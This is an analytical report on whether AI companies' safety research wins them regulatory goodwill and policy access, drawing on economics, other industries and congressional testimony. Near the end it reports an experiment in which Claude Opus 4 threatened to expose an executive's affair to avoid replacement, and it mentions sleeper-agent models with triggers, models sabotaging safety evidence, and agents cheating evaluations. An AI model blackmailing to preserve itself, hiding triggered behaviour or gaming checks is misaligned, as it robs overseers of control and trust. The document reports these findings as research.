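# Safety research as a source of regulatory goodwill and policy access for AI companies

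## How safety research could win a company influence over AI rules

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish research on how those systems can go wrong and how to prevent it. Legislators, government testers and the drafters of rules read this work, partly because much of what anyone knows about a new model comes from the people who trained it. Publishing may therefore bring a company regulatory goodwill, meaning officials' readiness to trust its information and intentions. It may also bring policy access, meaning chances to give officials its views while they are still making the rules, for instance at hearings, in drafting groups or through joint testing.

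On one view, this gives companies a reason to go on paying for the research. Spelled out, the argument is a chain of five links:

1. A company does safety research, and officials come to see the company as credible.
2. Because they see it as credible, officials give it access.
3. What the company tells them there shapes the rules.
4. The rules, or the relationships with officials, leave the company better off.
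5. The company spends part of that benefit on more research.

If every step works, the arrangement sustains itself, and the public gets safety research that no law required. But even if each step is plausible, the whole sequence may not be likely. If five independent steps each had an 80% chance of working, which is generous, all five would work only about a third of the time. That figure is illustrative, since the steps are probably not independent and a rich, well-connected company would find several of them easier at once.

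The rival reading stops at the fourth link. The company does the research, gains officials' trust, helps write rules that suit it, and keeps the gain. The two readings are hard to choose between because they predict the same events for most of the chain. A company scientist testifying before a Senate committee fits both, as does a statute that resembles a company's own policy. They differ on whether the rules serve the public as well as the company, and on where the money goes afterwards.

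In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim describes Anthropic's long-held theory that leading on AI gets a company "a seat at the table in Washington", from which it can argue for adequate rules. He then discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and that those evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would also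 override state laws on the most capable AI models. Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

He does credit the draft with better provisions on company security and on models escaping containment than its main competitor in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. He also suggests a motive other than profit, that Anthropic was protecting itself after the executive branch targeted it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates objected. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic could put its own text in front of lawmakers, but poor evidence about why they took the meeting, which might have been because of Anthropic's years of safety research, its size, or both.

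### The public bodies, and which of them can compel

The value of access depends on who grants it. The US Congress can pass federal laws that bind companies and can subpoena their executives, but in October 2026 its main bills on frontier AI were still proposals. State legislatures have moved faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

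The US government's AI testing body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of a September order from President Trump. The order told agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The center's job has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats almost word for word the remit in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary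 of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Under both, the center is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tests models under voluntary agreements, but it cannot make a company hand over a model.

An executive order of June 2026 left CAISSI without powers of its own. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but it gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). However, CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports. In June the department required Anthropic to get export licenses for two families of models, as Mills (2026) reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

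Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body that examines models, often before release. It too has relied on agreements with companies rather than legal power, and NIST lists joint tests by the British and American institutes. Unlike the other specialist bodies, the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under a law, the EU AI Act. The Office is part of the European Commission, which the Act allows to demand documents, evaluate models and, from August 2026, fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office also oversaw the drafting of the EU code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

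CAISI and UK AISI need a company's consent to test its models, so a testing agreement is access the company grants as much as access it wins. Goodwill may matter on both sides, and the agreement alone doesn't show which side was trying to win over the other.

### Alignment research and the wider field

People who argue that safety research can win a company influence over AI rules often overlook how many kinds of work the term covers. Safety research includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It also includes tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and security.

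Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. One threshold concerns human misuse, and covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns misaligned AI, and covers systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage themselves. Anthropic expects the misalignment risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe.

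Governments have mostly asked for research on misuse rather than misalignment. CAISI's remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Anthropic's promises lean the same way. It promises to write policy recommendations on advanced chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers, while for misaligned AI it promises to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies in public risk reports.

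If a research manager has money for one more team and wants to please the government's testers, the obvious choice is another group of biosecurity evaluators. A team studying whether models hide their intentions would take longer to produce anything a testing agency could use, and its results would be harder to explain. The company could therefore earn plenty of goodwill, profit from it, and put all the profit back into safety research without adding anything to alignment. The five-link chain would then hold for safety research as a whole but fail for alignment, the part many researchers worry about most.

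Officials already show some interest in alignment. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is close to alignment, and UK AISI funds alignment research by outside groups. Anthropic's draft bill includes a model evading its developer's controls among the grounds for blocking it. Officials' interest in alignment could grow as models do more on their own.

Companies also have reason to fund some alignment research without any regulatory goodwill. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the field into "alignment capabilities", which develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods worked. Anthropic acknowledged that the training methods often make a better product, and customers pay for better products. Alignment science has a weaker commercial case, because finding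 that a model is untrustworthy does little for sales. If regulatory goodwill affects research budgets at all, it would therefore matter most for alignment science.

### How Anthropic has put the claim

Anthropic's 2023 statement makes modest claims about politics. Its line about giving policymakers "the insights and tools they need" appears in a passage on the societal impacts of AI, not on alignment. Alignment science gets a political role if making advanced AI safe turns out to be close to impossible. Anthropic wrote that its job would then be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could act to stop dangerous development. A sufficiently alarming result could move a government regardless of who published it, in which case the research would shape rules through its findings rather than through the company's standing or access to policymakers.

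In February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) set out the "theory of change" behind the original version of September 2023. The company would tie safeguards to capability thresholds. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use what it had learned to press other companies and governments to do the same. It hoped that such policies would become industry standards or inform legislation.

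Anthropic judged the results to be mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic credits the principles behind these voluntary policies with helping to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. But the thresholds produced much less agreement about risk than Anthropic had hoped. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are out before such studies finish. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". It also wrote that safety-oriented discussion had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

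Anthropic benefits from claiming credit for the three sets of rules, so drafting records are a better guide to its influence than its own account. Its admissions of failure are more believable because they don't flatter the company, but they were also useful to it. In the same document, Anthropic replaced a commitment to act alone with a narrower set of company plans and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry, and it justified the change partly by pointing to slow government action.

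Anthropic has described the effects of openness differently to different audiences. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that sharing its safety work "strengthens rather than weakens our work". A year later, in the filing for its stock market listing, it told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The filing also warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Lawyers fill such filings with everything that might go wrong, so the warning about backlash carries less weight than the statement about scrutiny, which describes something that has already happened. If Anthropic is right about the scrutiny, publishing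 safety research can sometimes reduce regulators' goodwill toward a company.

These statements all come from one company, and they are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google DeepMind reason.

### What evidence would bear on each link

The most direct evidence of whether safety research earns a company credibility with officials is what those officials say in interviews and which documents they choose to cite. The research's effect is hard to isolate because the companies with the most safety research also tend to have strong models and a lot of money, either of which could impress an official. The best comparison would be between companies with equally capable models but very different research records.

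Evidence on whether credibility leads to access includes witness lists, comment files, meeting records and testing agreements. Here too, factors other than research help companies gain access. In a 2025 statement on American AI leadership, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to White House events that its executives had attended, policy staff hired from both parties and an advisory council that included former senior Trump officials. If companies that do little safety research get the same invitations, research is probably not what earns them.

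Drafting histories can show whether access shapes rules, provided they include the early drafts and the company's submissions as well as the final text. A resemblance between the rules and a company's practices is weak evidence of influence. When a California working group published draft recommendations on frontier AI, Anthropic replied that many of them already reflected industry practices it followed. The drafters may have copied the companies or reached the same sensible idea by themselves, or the companies may have expected a rule and adopted the practice early. A change that appears in the text right after a company asked for it, and that nobody else wanted, would be much stronger evidence.

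The company benefits from lower compliance costs than its rivals and from less visible advantages, such as government contracts or early warning of new rules. A law that requires what a company already does costs it little, but may still be a good law. Anyone who accuses a company of bending the rules in its favor would have to show that the public lost something, such as a stronger enforcement clause that was removed at the company's request.

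Budgets, staff numbers, shares of computing power and kept promises can help show whether the prospect of goodwill leads companies to fund alignment research, as long as they separate alignment from other work. Company statements are weaker evidence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentator's close reading of the listing documents, finds the company playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. But a company courting investors has reason to sound thrifty whatever it plans to spend. Changes in these measures over time would reveal more. If a government turns against a company and the company's alignment budget stays the same, something other than goodwill was motivating the research.

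## What economic theory and other industries lead us to expect

Chemical makers and soft-drink companies were funding good works and lobbying their regulators long before AI companies did either. Economists and political scientists have several theories, and less data, about how funding good works helps a company's lobbying. The theories differ on why officials listen to a company, and therefore on whether a company seeking influence would fund more alignment research or just hire better lobbyists.

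### Research as a costly signal

Officials cannot easily see whether an AI company is careful, so a careful company may try to show it by doing something that a careless one would find too expensive. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Their usual example is a university degree, which can show an employer that an applicant is able, as long as less able people would find it too hard to earn.

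Suppose there are two AI companies, one careful and one careless, and officials give access to any company that does a certain amount of safety research. Access is worth 4 to either company, in arbitrary units and with invented numbers. The research costs the careful company 2, because it already employs people who want to do the work and has few embarrassing results to fear. It costs the careless company 6, because it would have to hire those people and then publish or fix what they found. The careful company does the research and gains 2, while the careless company doesn't do it because it would lose 2. Officials can therefore tell the two companies apart by seeing which one does the research.

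Now suppose access is worth 8, perhaps because the government has started writing rules that could keep a model off the market. The careful company gains 6 by doing the research and the careless one gains 2, so both do it. An official who gave a company a 50% chance of being careful before reading its papers should give it the same chance afterward. Research helps the official tell the two companies apart only when access is worth more than the research costs the careful company and less than it costs the careless one.

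If governments rewarded safety research more generously, companies would do more of it, but past a certain point officials could no longer use it to tell careful companies from careless ones. Officials could then require more research. If they required half as much again, the research would cost the careful company 3 and the careless one 9, and the careless one would drop out. But to set the right requirement, officials would need to know a good deal about each company's research costs, and that information would come from the companies themselves.

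A further problem is that some safety research improves products. If access is again worth 4 and the research also adds 3 to the value of each company's products, the careless company's net cost falls from 6 to 3. It now gains 1 by investing, so both companies again do the research. The careful company's net cost is below zero, so it would do the research even without the offer of access. Goodwill therefore changes only the careless company's decision.

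| Situation | Careful company's gain | Careless company's gain | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access worth 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Careful only |
| Access worth 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Both |
| Access worth 8, officials require half as much research again | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Careful only |
| Access worth 4, research improves products by 3 | 4 − 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 − 6 + 3 = 1 | Both |

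The public might not mind why a company does safety research. If a careless company develops a good way to detect deception in AI models, others can still use it. But officials who want to know which companies to trust should look at work that does little for sales, such as alignment science.

All this assumes that officials can tell real safety research from imitations. If they can't, a careless company can earn the same goodwill without paying for the real research. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang examined whether American companies use social responsibility to get closer to their senators. Companies issued more press releases about social responsibility when a senator from their state chaired a relevant committee, but the releases were mostly about less costly activities.

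A good reputation seems to bring access to policymakers. In *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, Werner (2015) compared the social responsibility reputations of large American companies in the S&P 500 with their appearances as witnesses before Congress over 11 years, accounting for their finances and political activity. Companies with stronger reputations got more access, though the size of the difference depended on how politically active the company already was and on the policymakers' party.

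Werner's study is the best statistical support for the claim that credibility leads to access. It is less helpful in showing that research leads to credibility. Werner measured how responsible companies appeared to be, so a company that only looked responsible would have counted the same as one that was. A reputation for treating workers well or recycling is also different from a reputation for knowing what a new AI model can do.

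According to Rice Business, a publication of Rice University's business school, a study by Schuler and Rehbein found that companies that used lobbyists were significantly more likely to appear before Congress on trade policy or sit on an important trade advisory body. Donations to the political committees of trade subcommittee members also helped. How much a policy would affect a company made no statistically significant difference to whether Congress invited it.

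Investors seem to value invitations to testify before Congress. Researchers who studied Fortune 500 companies that testified between 2004 and 2014 found that the companies earned positive returns after appearing before a committee, according to the University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*.

### Free help for legislators who already agree

In the signaling model, an official is trying to work out whom to believe. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from a different problem, legislators' lack of time.

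Lobbyists mostly give money to legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to buy votes, because the money should then go to legislators who are undecided. The sums are also strangely small. One careful study of farm groups implied that the groups had bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 per legislator. The theory that lobbyists work by persuasion has a similar problem, since it also predicts that they will go to the undecided, and they mostly don't. Neither theory explains very well why Congress keeps inviting think tanks that have no campaign money to give.

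Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is a subsidy. A legislator who wants to change a policy has to draft text, find allies and negotiate, and she has too few staff to work hard on every issue she cares about. A lobbyist who already wants roughly the same policy gives her free information, political intelligence and labor, so she does more on that issue than she could have done alone. The lobbyist hasn't changed her mind or bought her vote. She may look like the lobbyist's agent from outside, but she is pursuing her own goals.

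Safety research would fit this argument. A Senate aide who covers technology, banking and transport might have one afternoon for AI. A company that sends a clear briefing, some draft text and a scientist's phone number saves that aide a week's work at no charge. The aide only needs to believe that the briefing is right and that somebody will answer the phone, not that the company is unusually virtuous. Hall and Miler extended the argument to oversight, where lobbyists give similar help to legislators who want to challenge a government agency's actions.

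If this is how research helps, the research-sustaining view looks weaker. The useful product is the briefing, and a company can write good briefings with a modest amount of science, including other people's. Beyond that, another dollar probably buys more influence when spent on policy work than on research. The company can also choose whom to help. Without saying anything false, it could give its best material to legislators whose ideas suit it and leave those who want stricter rules without help.

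Hall and Deardorff present their theory as an addition to other theories of lobbying, not as an explanation of all lobbying. A bill that resembles a company's position often looks suspicious, but their theory offers an innocent explanation, which is that the legislator may have held that position first.

Companies also make politically useful charitable donations, and economists have estimated how much they give this way. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied the charitable foundations of 324 large American companies between 1998 and 2014. In one of their examples, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman who sat on the Financial Services Committee when Walmart was fighting the card companies over fees.

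Bertrand and colleagues found that when a member of the House of Representatives joined a committee that handled issues a company lobbied on, the company's foundation tended to give more to charities in that member's district. They counted how many of each company's lobbying issues fell under each member's committees, then compared the same foundation's giving to the same district as that count changed, so a company's fondness for its home town can't explain the result. A nonprofit was also more than four times as likely to get corporate grants if a politician sat on its board, after accounting for its size, sector and state.

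A 10% increase in shared issues went with only about 0.4% more charity, but about 6.4% more in contributions from the company's political action committee, the body through which it gives to candidates. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that those contributions are entirely political, so they took the ratio of the two responses, 6.3%, as the share of charity that is political. Some of their other calculations put it as high as 15.9%. At 6.3%, about $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that American companies gave away in 2014 would have been political, 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates. The estimate assumes that a committee seat makes charity and campaign money more useful to the company in the same proportion. If the increase is twice as large for campaign money, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6%.

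These numbers are the closest we have to a measurement of the fifth link, in which political benefits lead companies to fund good works. Companies spent more on a public good when it was politically useful, but by this estimate about 94% of the spending had other causes. If safety budgets respond to politics about as much as charity budgets do, the pursuit of goodwill would account for a small share of them, and outsiders might not be able to see it in the accounts. Safety research could respond more strongly than charity because officials who write AI rules can use it in their work, or less strongly because companies need some of it for their products anyway.

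Bertrand and colleagues also point out that political motives can misdirect donations. A mediocre charity in a politically useful district may get a grant instead of an excellent one elsewhere. AI companies would make the same mistake if they funded whatever safety research officials liked.

### Voluntary restraint to keep laws away

A company may also do safety work so that a law looks unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when that strategy is profitable, using pollution as their example. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter law, which takes time and money. If consumers organize, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the companies make and sell their products.

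Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 3. They will then settle for any voluntary clean-up worth at least 7 to them. If campaigning would cost them more than 10, they won't do it, and companies needn't do anything. If it would cost them almost nothing, companies would have to offer nearly as much as the law would, and may prefer to fight it. So we should expect voluntary restraint when the public could realistically get a law passed, but only with difficulty.

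In an earlier version of the paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) tested this on 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate at the time. Releases of those chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, in an analysis that accounted for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. Since 1987 the federal government had also required companies to publish how much they released, which may have made the threat of regulation more serious in most states.

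In one economic model, companies that voluntarily clean up pollution to head off a law can leave both themselves and consumers better off. Both sides avoid the expense of a political fight, and under certain conditions consumers refrain from lobbying only if the voluntary offer is better than what they would have won. Even so, the amount of clean-up can be further from the ideal than it would have been under a law. On this theory, a company that does safety research to head off legislation isn't necessarily cheating the public.

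But the theory requires the voluntary clean-up to be binding. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment is unlikely to remove it if the bill fails, but an AI company can rewrite its safety policy at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to act unilaterally. A company can't take back findings that others have read, but it can stop funding new research. If supporters of a law expect this, a voluntary promise shouldn't persuade them to give up on it.

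Companies have other reasons to act early. Those that cut pollution, for example, may hope to face fewer inspections or to prompt tighter standards that hurt competitors (Innes and Sam 2008). Governments may also have mixed reasons for accepting voluntary arrangements. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) examined programs in which a government gives companies some technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these programs as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. Either explanation could apply to CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with AI companies.

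The best-known case of voluntary restraint that wasn't binding is from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People far from any plant didn't distinguish one company from another, so the better companies suffered too. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

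*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the industry's trade association, which did not require an outside check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

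Bad performers might join such a program to hide among the good ones, and companies might adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. King and Lenox compared members with companies that hadn't joined and concluded that the pressure of shared norms had not been enough to prevent opportunism, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. They describe the danger as a "smoke screen", in which a common standard makes companies look alike, as happens in the signaling model when access is worth 8. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide itself had used the program as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

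The nuclear power industry did better. Its safety body twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism of Responsible Care by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included outside verification. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs rely on clear and impartial evaluation, and on either pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. King added that, according to a federal report, the research had helped improve Responsible Care.

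Frontier safety frameworks have some of the weaknesses of the original codes. A company writes its own, decides for itself whether it has complied, and can change the text. If many companies publish similar frameworks and papers, officials may find it harder to tell which companies are serious about safety.

### When influence counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can use it against competitors. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Companies have much more reason to organize than the public does, because a few companies each stand to gain a lot from a favorable rule while millions of people each lose a little. Dickinson, a law professor, expects industry to benefit in the same way from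 laws written specially for AI, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm.

Stigler's argument applies even if the safety research is excellent. A company that has already spent heavily on research would benefit from a law that forced its rivals to spend as much, and a start-up would find that requirement much harder to meet than an established competitor would. The law might make AI safer but also leave the public with fewer companies to choose from.

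In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a less deliberate process, which she called information capture. A regulator has to deal with the technical material it receives, and companies with large staffs can submit far more than anyone else. Eventually the regulator depends on the companies to explain the subject, and groups with less money can't keep up. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) found little sign that public comments alone have this effect on AI policy. But companies reach officials in other ways, and the worry applies to any large body of technical work, including honest work. A small agency might be unable to check a 300-page report on a model's behavior, even if the report is admirably open.

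Regulators can guard against information capture by hearing from people with no stake in the outcome, but companies can undermine this defense by paying those people. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues returned to corporate charity in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), which examines what nonprofits told the government after receiving corporate grants. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency skips these steps. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. It covered 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received a grant and commented at least once.

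In the year after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. Their comments were also more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule, especially just after a grant. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the donor's comment than to other companies' comments.

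Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The nonprofits may be selling their opinions, or companies may be funding nonprofits that already agree with them, so that those nonprofits can afford to speak up. Some cases fit the first explanation.

 

After Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and began calling the evidence "unclear". The statistics also suggest that grants influence nonprofits, because a given company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a grant than at other times. The only innocent explanation is that companies timed their grants to moments when the two happened to agree. Even then, officials would be misled, because they would count the nonprofit as an independent voice.

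How much the companies gained is less clear. Love, whose work Tran and colleagues summarize, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

AI companies fund some outside safety research, which gives officials the same problem they have in other industries. When a company and a university laboratory give the same advice, officials need to know whether the company funds the laboratory. Disclosing the grant would be easy and would solve much of this problem.

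These theories don't justify calling every rule that suits an industry captured. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing regulatory capture, set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Tran and colleagues summarize Carpenter as saying that a match between a rule and one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture.

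It is hard to say what the public interest requires of AI companies because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and many arguments about capture are really about that danger. Wagner's information capture is also hard to fit into this standard, because a regulator can become dependent on companies that never meant to mislead it.

### What carries over to AI

The two theories about information, the subsidy theory and information capture, probably carry over best and should apply to AI with some force. The companies that train the most capable models know things about them that hardly anyone else does, whereas chemical regulators could at least hire chemists who understood the plants. Legislative staff are also as short of time as they were in 2006.

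Pre-emption applies less well to AI. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that companies were identical and all wanted weaker rules, and found that pre-emption is easier when companies can coordinate. There are few frontier AI companies, which should help them coordinate, but they don't want the same rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and its draft federal bill competes with another in Congress.

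Pollution is also much easier to measure than alignment. Anyone could look up how many pounds of a chemical a factory had released, so King and Lenox could compare companies inside and outside Responsible Care. There is no agreed measure of how well a company has aligned its models, which makes it easier for a careless company to pass as a careful one. But government testers can examine an AI model directly, and the more they learn that way, the less they need to infer from a company's research record.

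The biggest difference between charity and safety research is that the research can inform policymakers about a company's products. A senator would learn nothing about whether those products are dangerous from a grant to a food bank, but might from a paper on deceptive models, and might then want stricter rules. The studies of charity and reputation don't account for this, so they could overstate how reliably research earns goodwill.

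Nobody can simply repeat these studies on AI companies. Werner had 11 years of data on hundreds of companies, and Bertrand and colleagues had data covering longer periods. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and governments have only been writing rules for them for a few years. Much American AI policy has also come through executive orders, state laws and voluntary agreements, which don't leave the kind of record federal rulemaking does.

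### Observations that would favor each reading

If goodwill really does sustain research, then we should expect to see some of the following:

- Companies spend more on alignment as access becomes more valuable, including on work that doesn't improve their products.
- Among companies with similar models and lobbying budgets, those with better research get more access.
- Officials ask for stronger evidence once every company can meet the old standard, and companies produce it.
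- Companies publish findings that reflect badly on their own models and keep their access afterwards.
- Companies agree to outside checks, or to penalties that make their research commitments hard to abandon.

Other observations would favor capture:

- Lobbying and political money predict access, and research adds nothing once we account for them.
- Companies weaken their voluntary commitments soon after the threat of a law has passed.
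- Research spending shifts toward cheap, visible projects when an important official takes an interest.
- Rules put heavy costs on new competitors and ask almost nothing of the companies that helped write them.
- Groups that back a company's position turn out to have taken its money without telling officials.
- A protection that the public had good reason to want disappears from a draft after a company objects to it.

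A law requiring every developer to fund alignment research would be hard to classify, because it would increase the research but could also protect the established companies that asked for it.

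## How company research reaches lawmakers through testimony and written comments

Legislators are more likely to learn about a company's research from one of its executives at a hearing, or from an article an aide passed on, than from the papers themselves. Federal agencies also receive such research in written comments. Hearings and comments leave public records, so we can compare what the researchers found with what the company asked for and what officials then did. These records are good evidence that officials heard about a result, but much weaker evidence that it changed their minds.

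### The 2023 Senate hearings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing the safety of GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it. He asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models, and to require safety standards and independent audits. The testing suggested that OpenAI took some care, but it did little to support the case for licensing in particular.

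Dario Amodei tied his requests more closely to research when he appeared before the same subcommittee that July. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that models could supply some of the steps that are hard to learn from textbooks or a web search, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei told the senators that models might fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. He asked for a more secure supply chain for AI chips and models, a testing regime for new models, and money for research on how to measure what models can do. The study supported only the modest claim about existing models, so senators had to decide how far to trust Amodei's more alarming forecast.

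Senators stumped Amodei with questions about Anthropic's relationship with Google, as Palazzolo reported in *Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship*.

That September the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing body much like the one Altman had suggested, but Congress never passed the proposal. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that technology executives "loosely endorsed" regulation at a closed Senate meeting that month, but that there was little agreement on what it should look like.

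### The blackmail experiment and the ban on state AI laws

In June 2025, the Senate was considering a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the plan in the New York Times, opening with a safety experiment that Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier.

The researchers had asked Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, to work as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

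Amodei called the ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He wanted Congress to pass a national transparency standard instead. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and explain what they had done about the risks they found. States could pass similar laws in the meantime, and the national standard could later replace them.

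The experiment is a fair argument for transparency. A model had behaved in a way its developer didn't intend, and outsiders knew about it only because Anthropic had chosen to test the model and publish the result. The experiment is a weaker argument for leaving states free to act, which Amodei defended by citing the speed of AI progress and the lack of a federal plan. Amodei said Anthropic already published such results voluntarily, so the standard would have required little change from the company.

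Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, described the same experiment to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25. He said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen the behavior in the real world. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is unusually good evidence of how members of Congress react to alignment research.

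Representative Neal Dunn had read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because the companies building the technology do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then start behaving badly. Clark cited other Anthropic research on "sleeper agents", models that seem normal until a trigger word or phrase appears. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check one model for this.

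"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. But he ended by asking the witnesses to keep talking to Congress, because "we need the input from experts like you". The exchange suggests that research can earn a company credibility and, through it, more access, although Dunn was thanking the whole panel, and the other two witnesses didn't work for AI companies.

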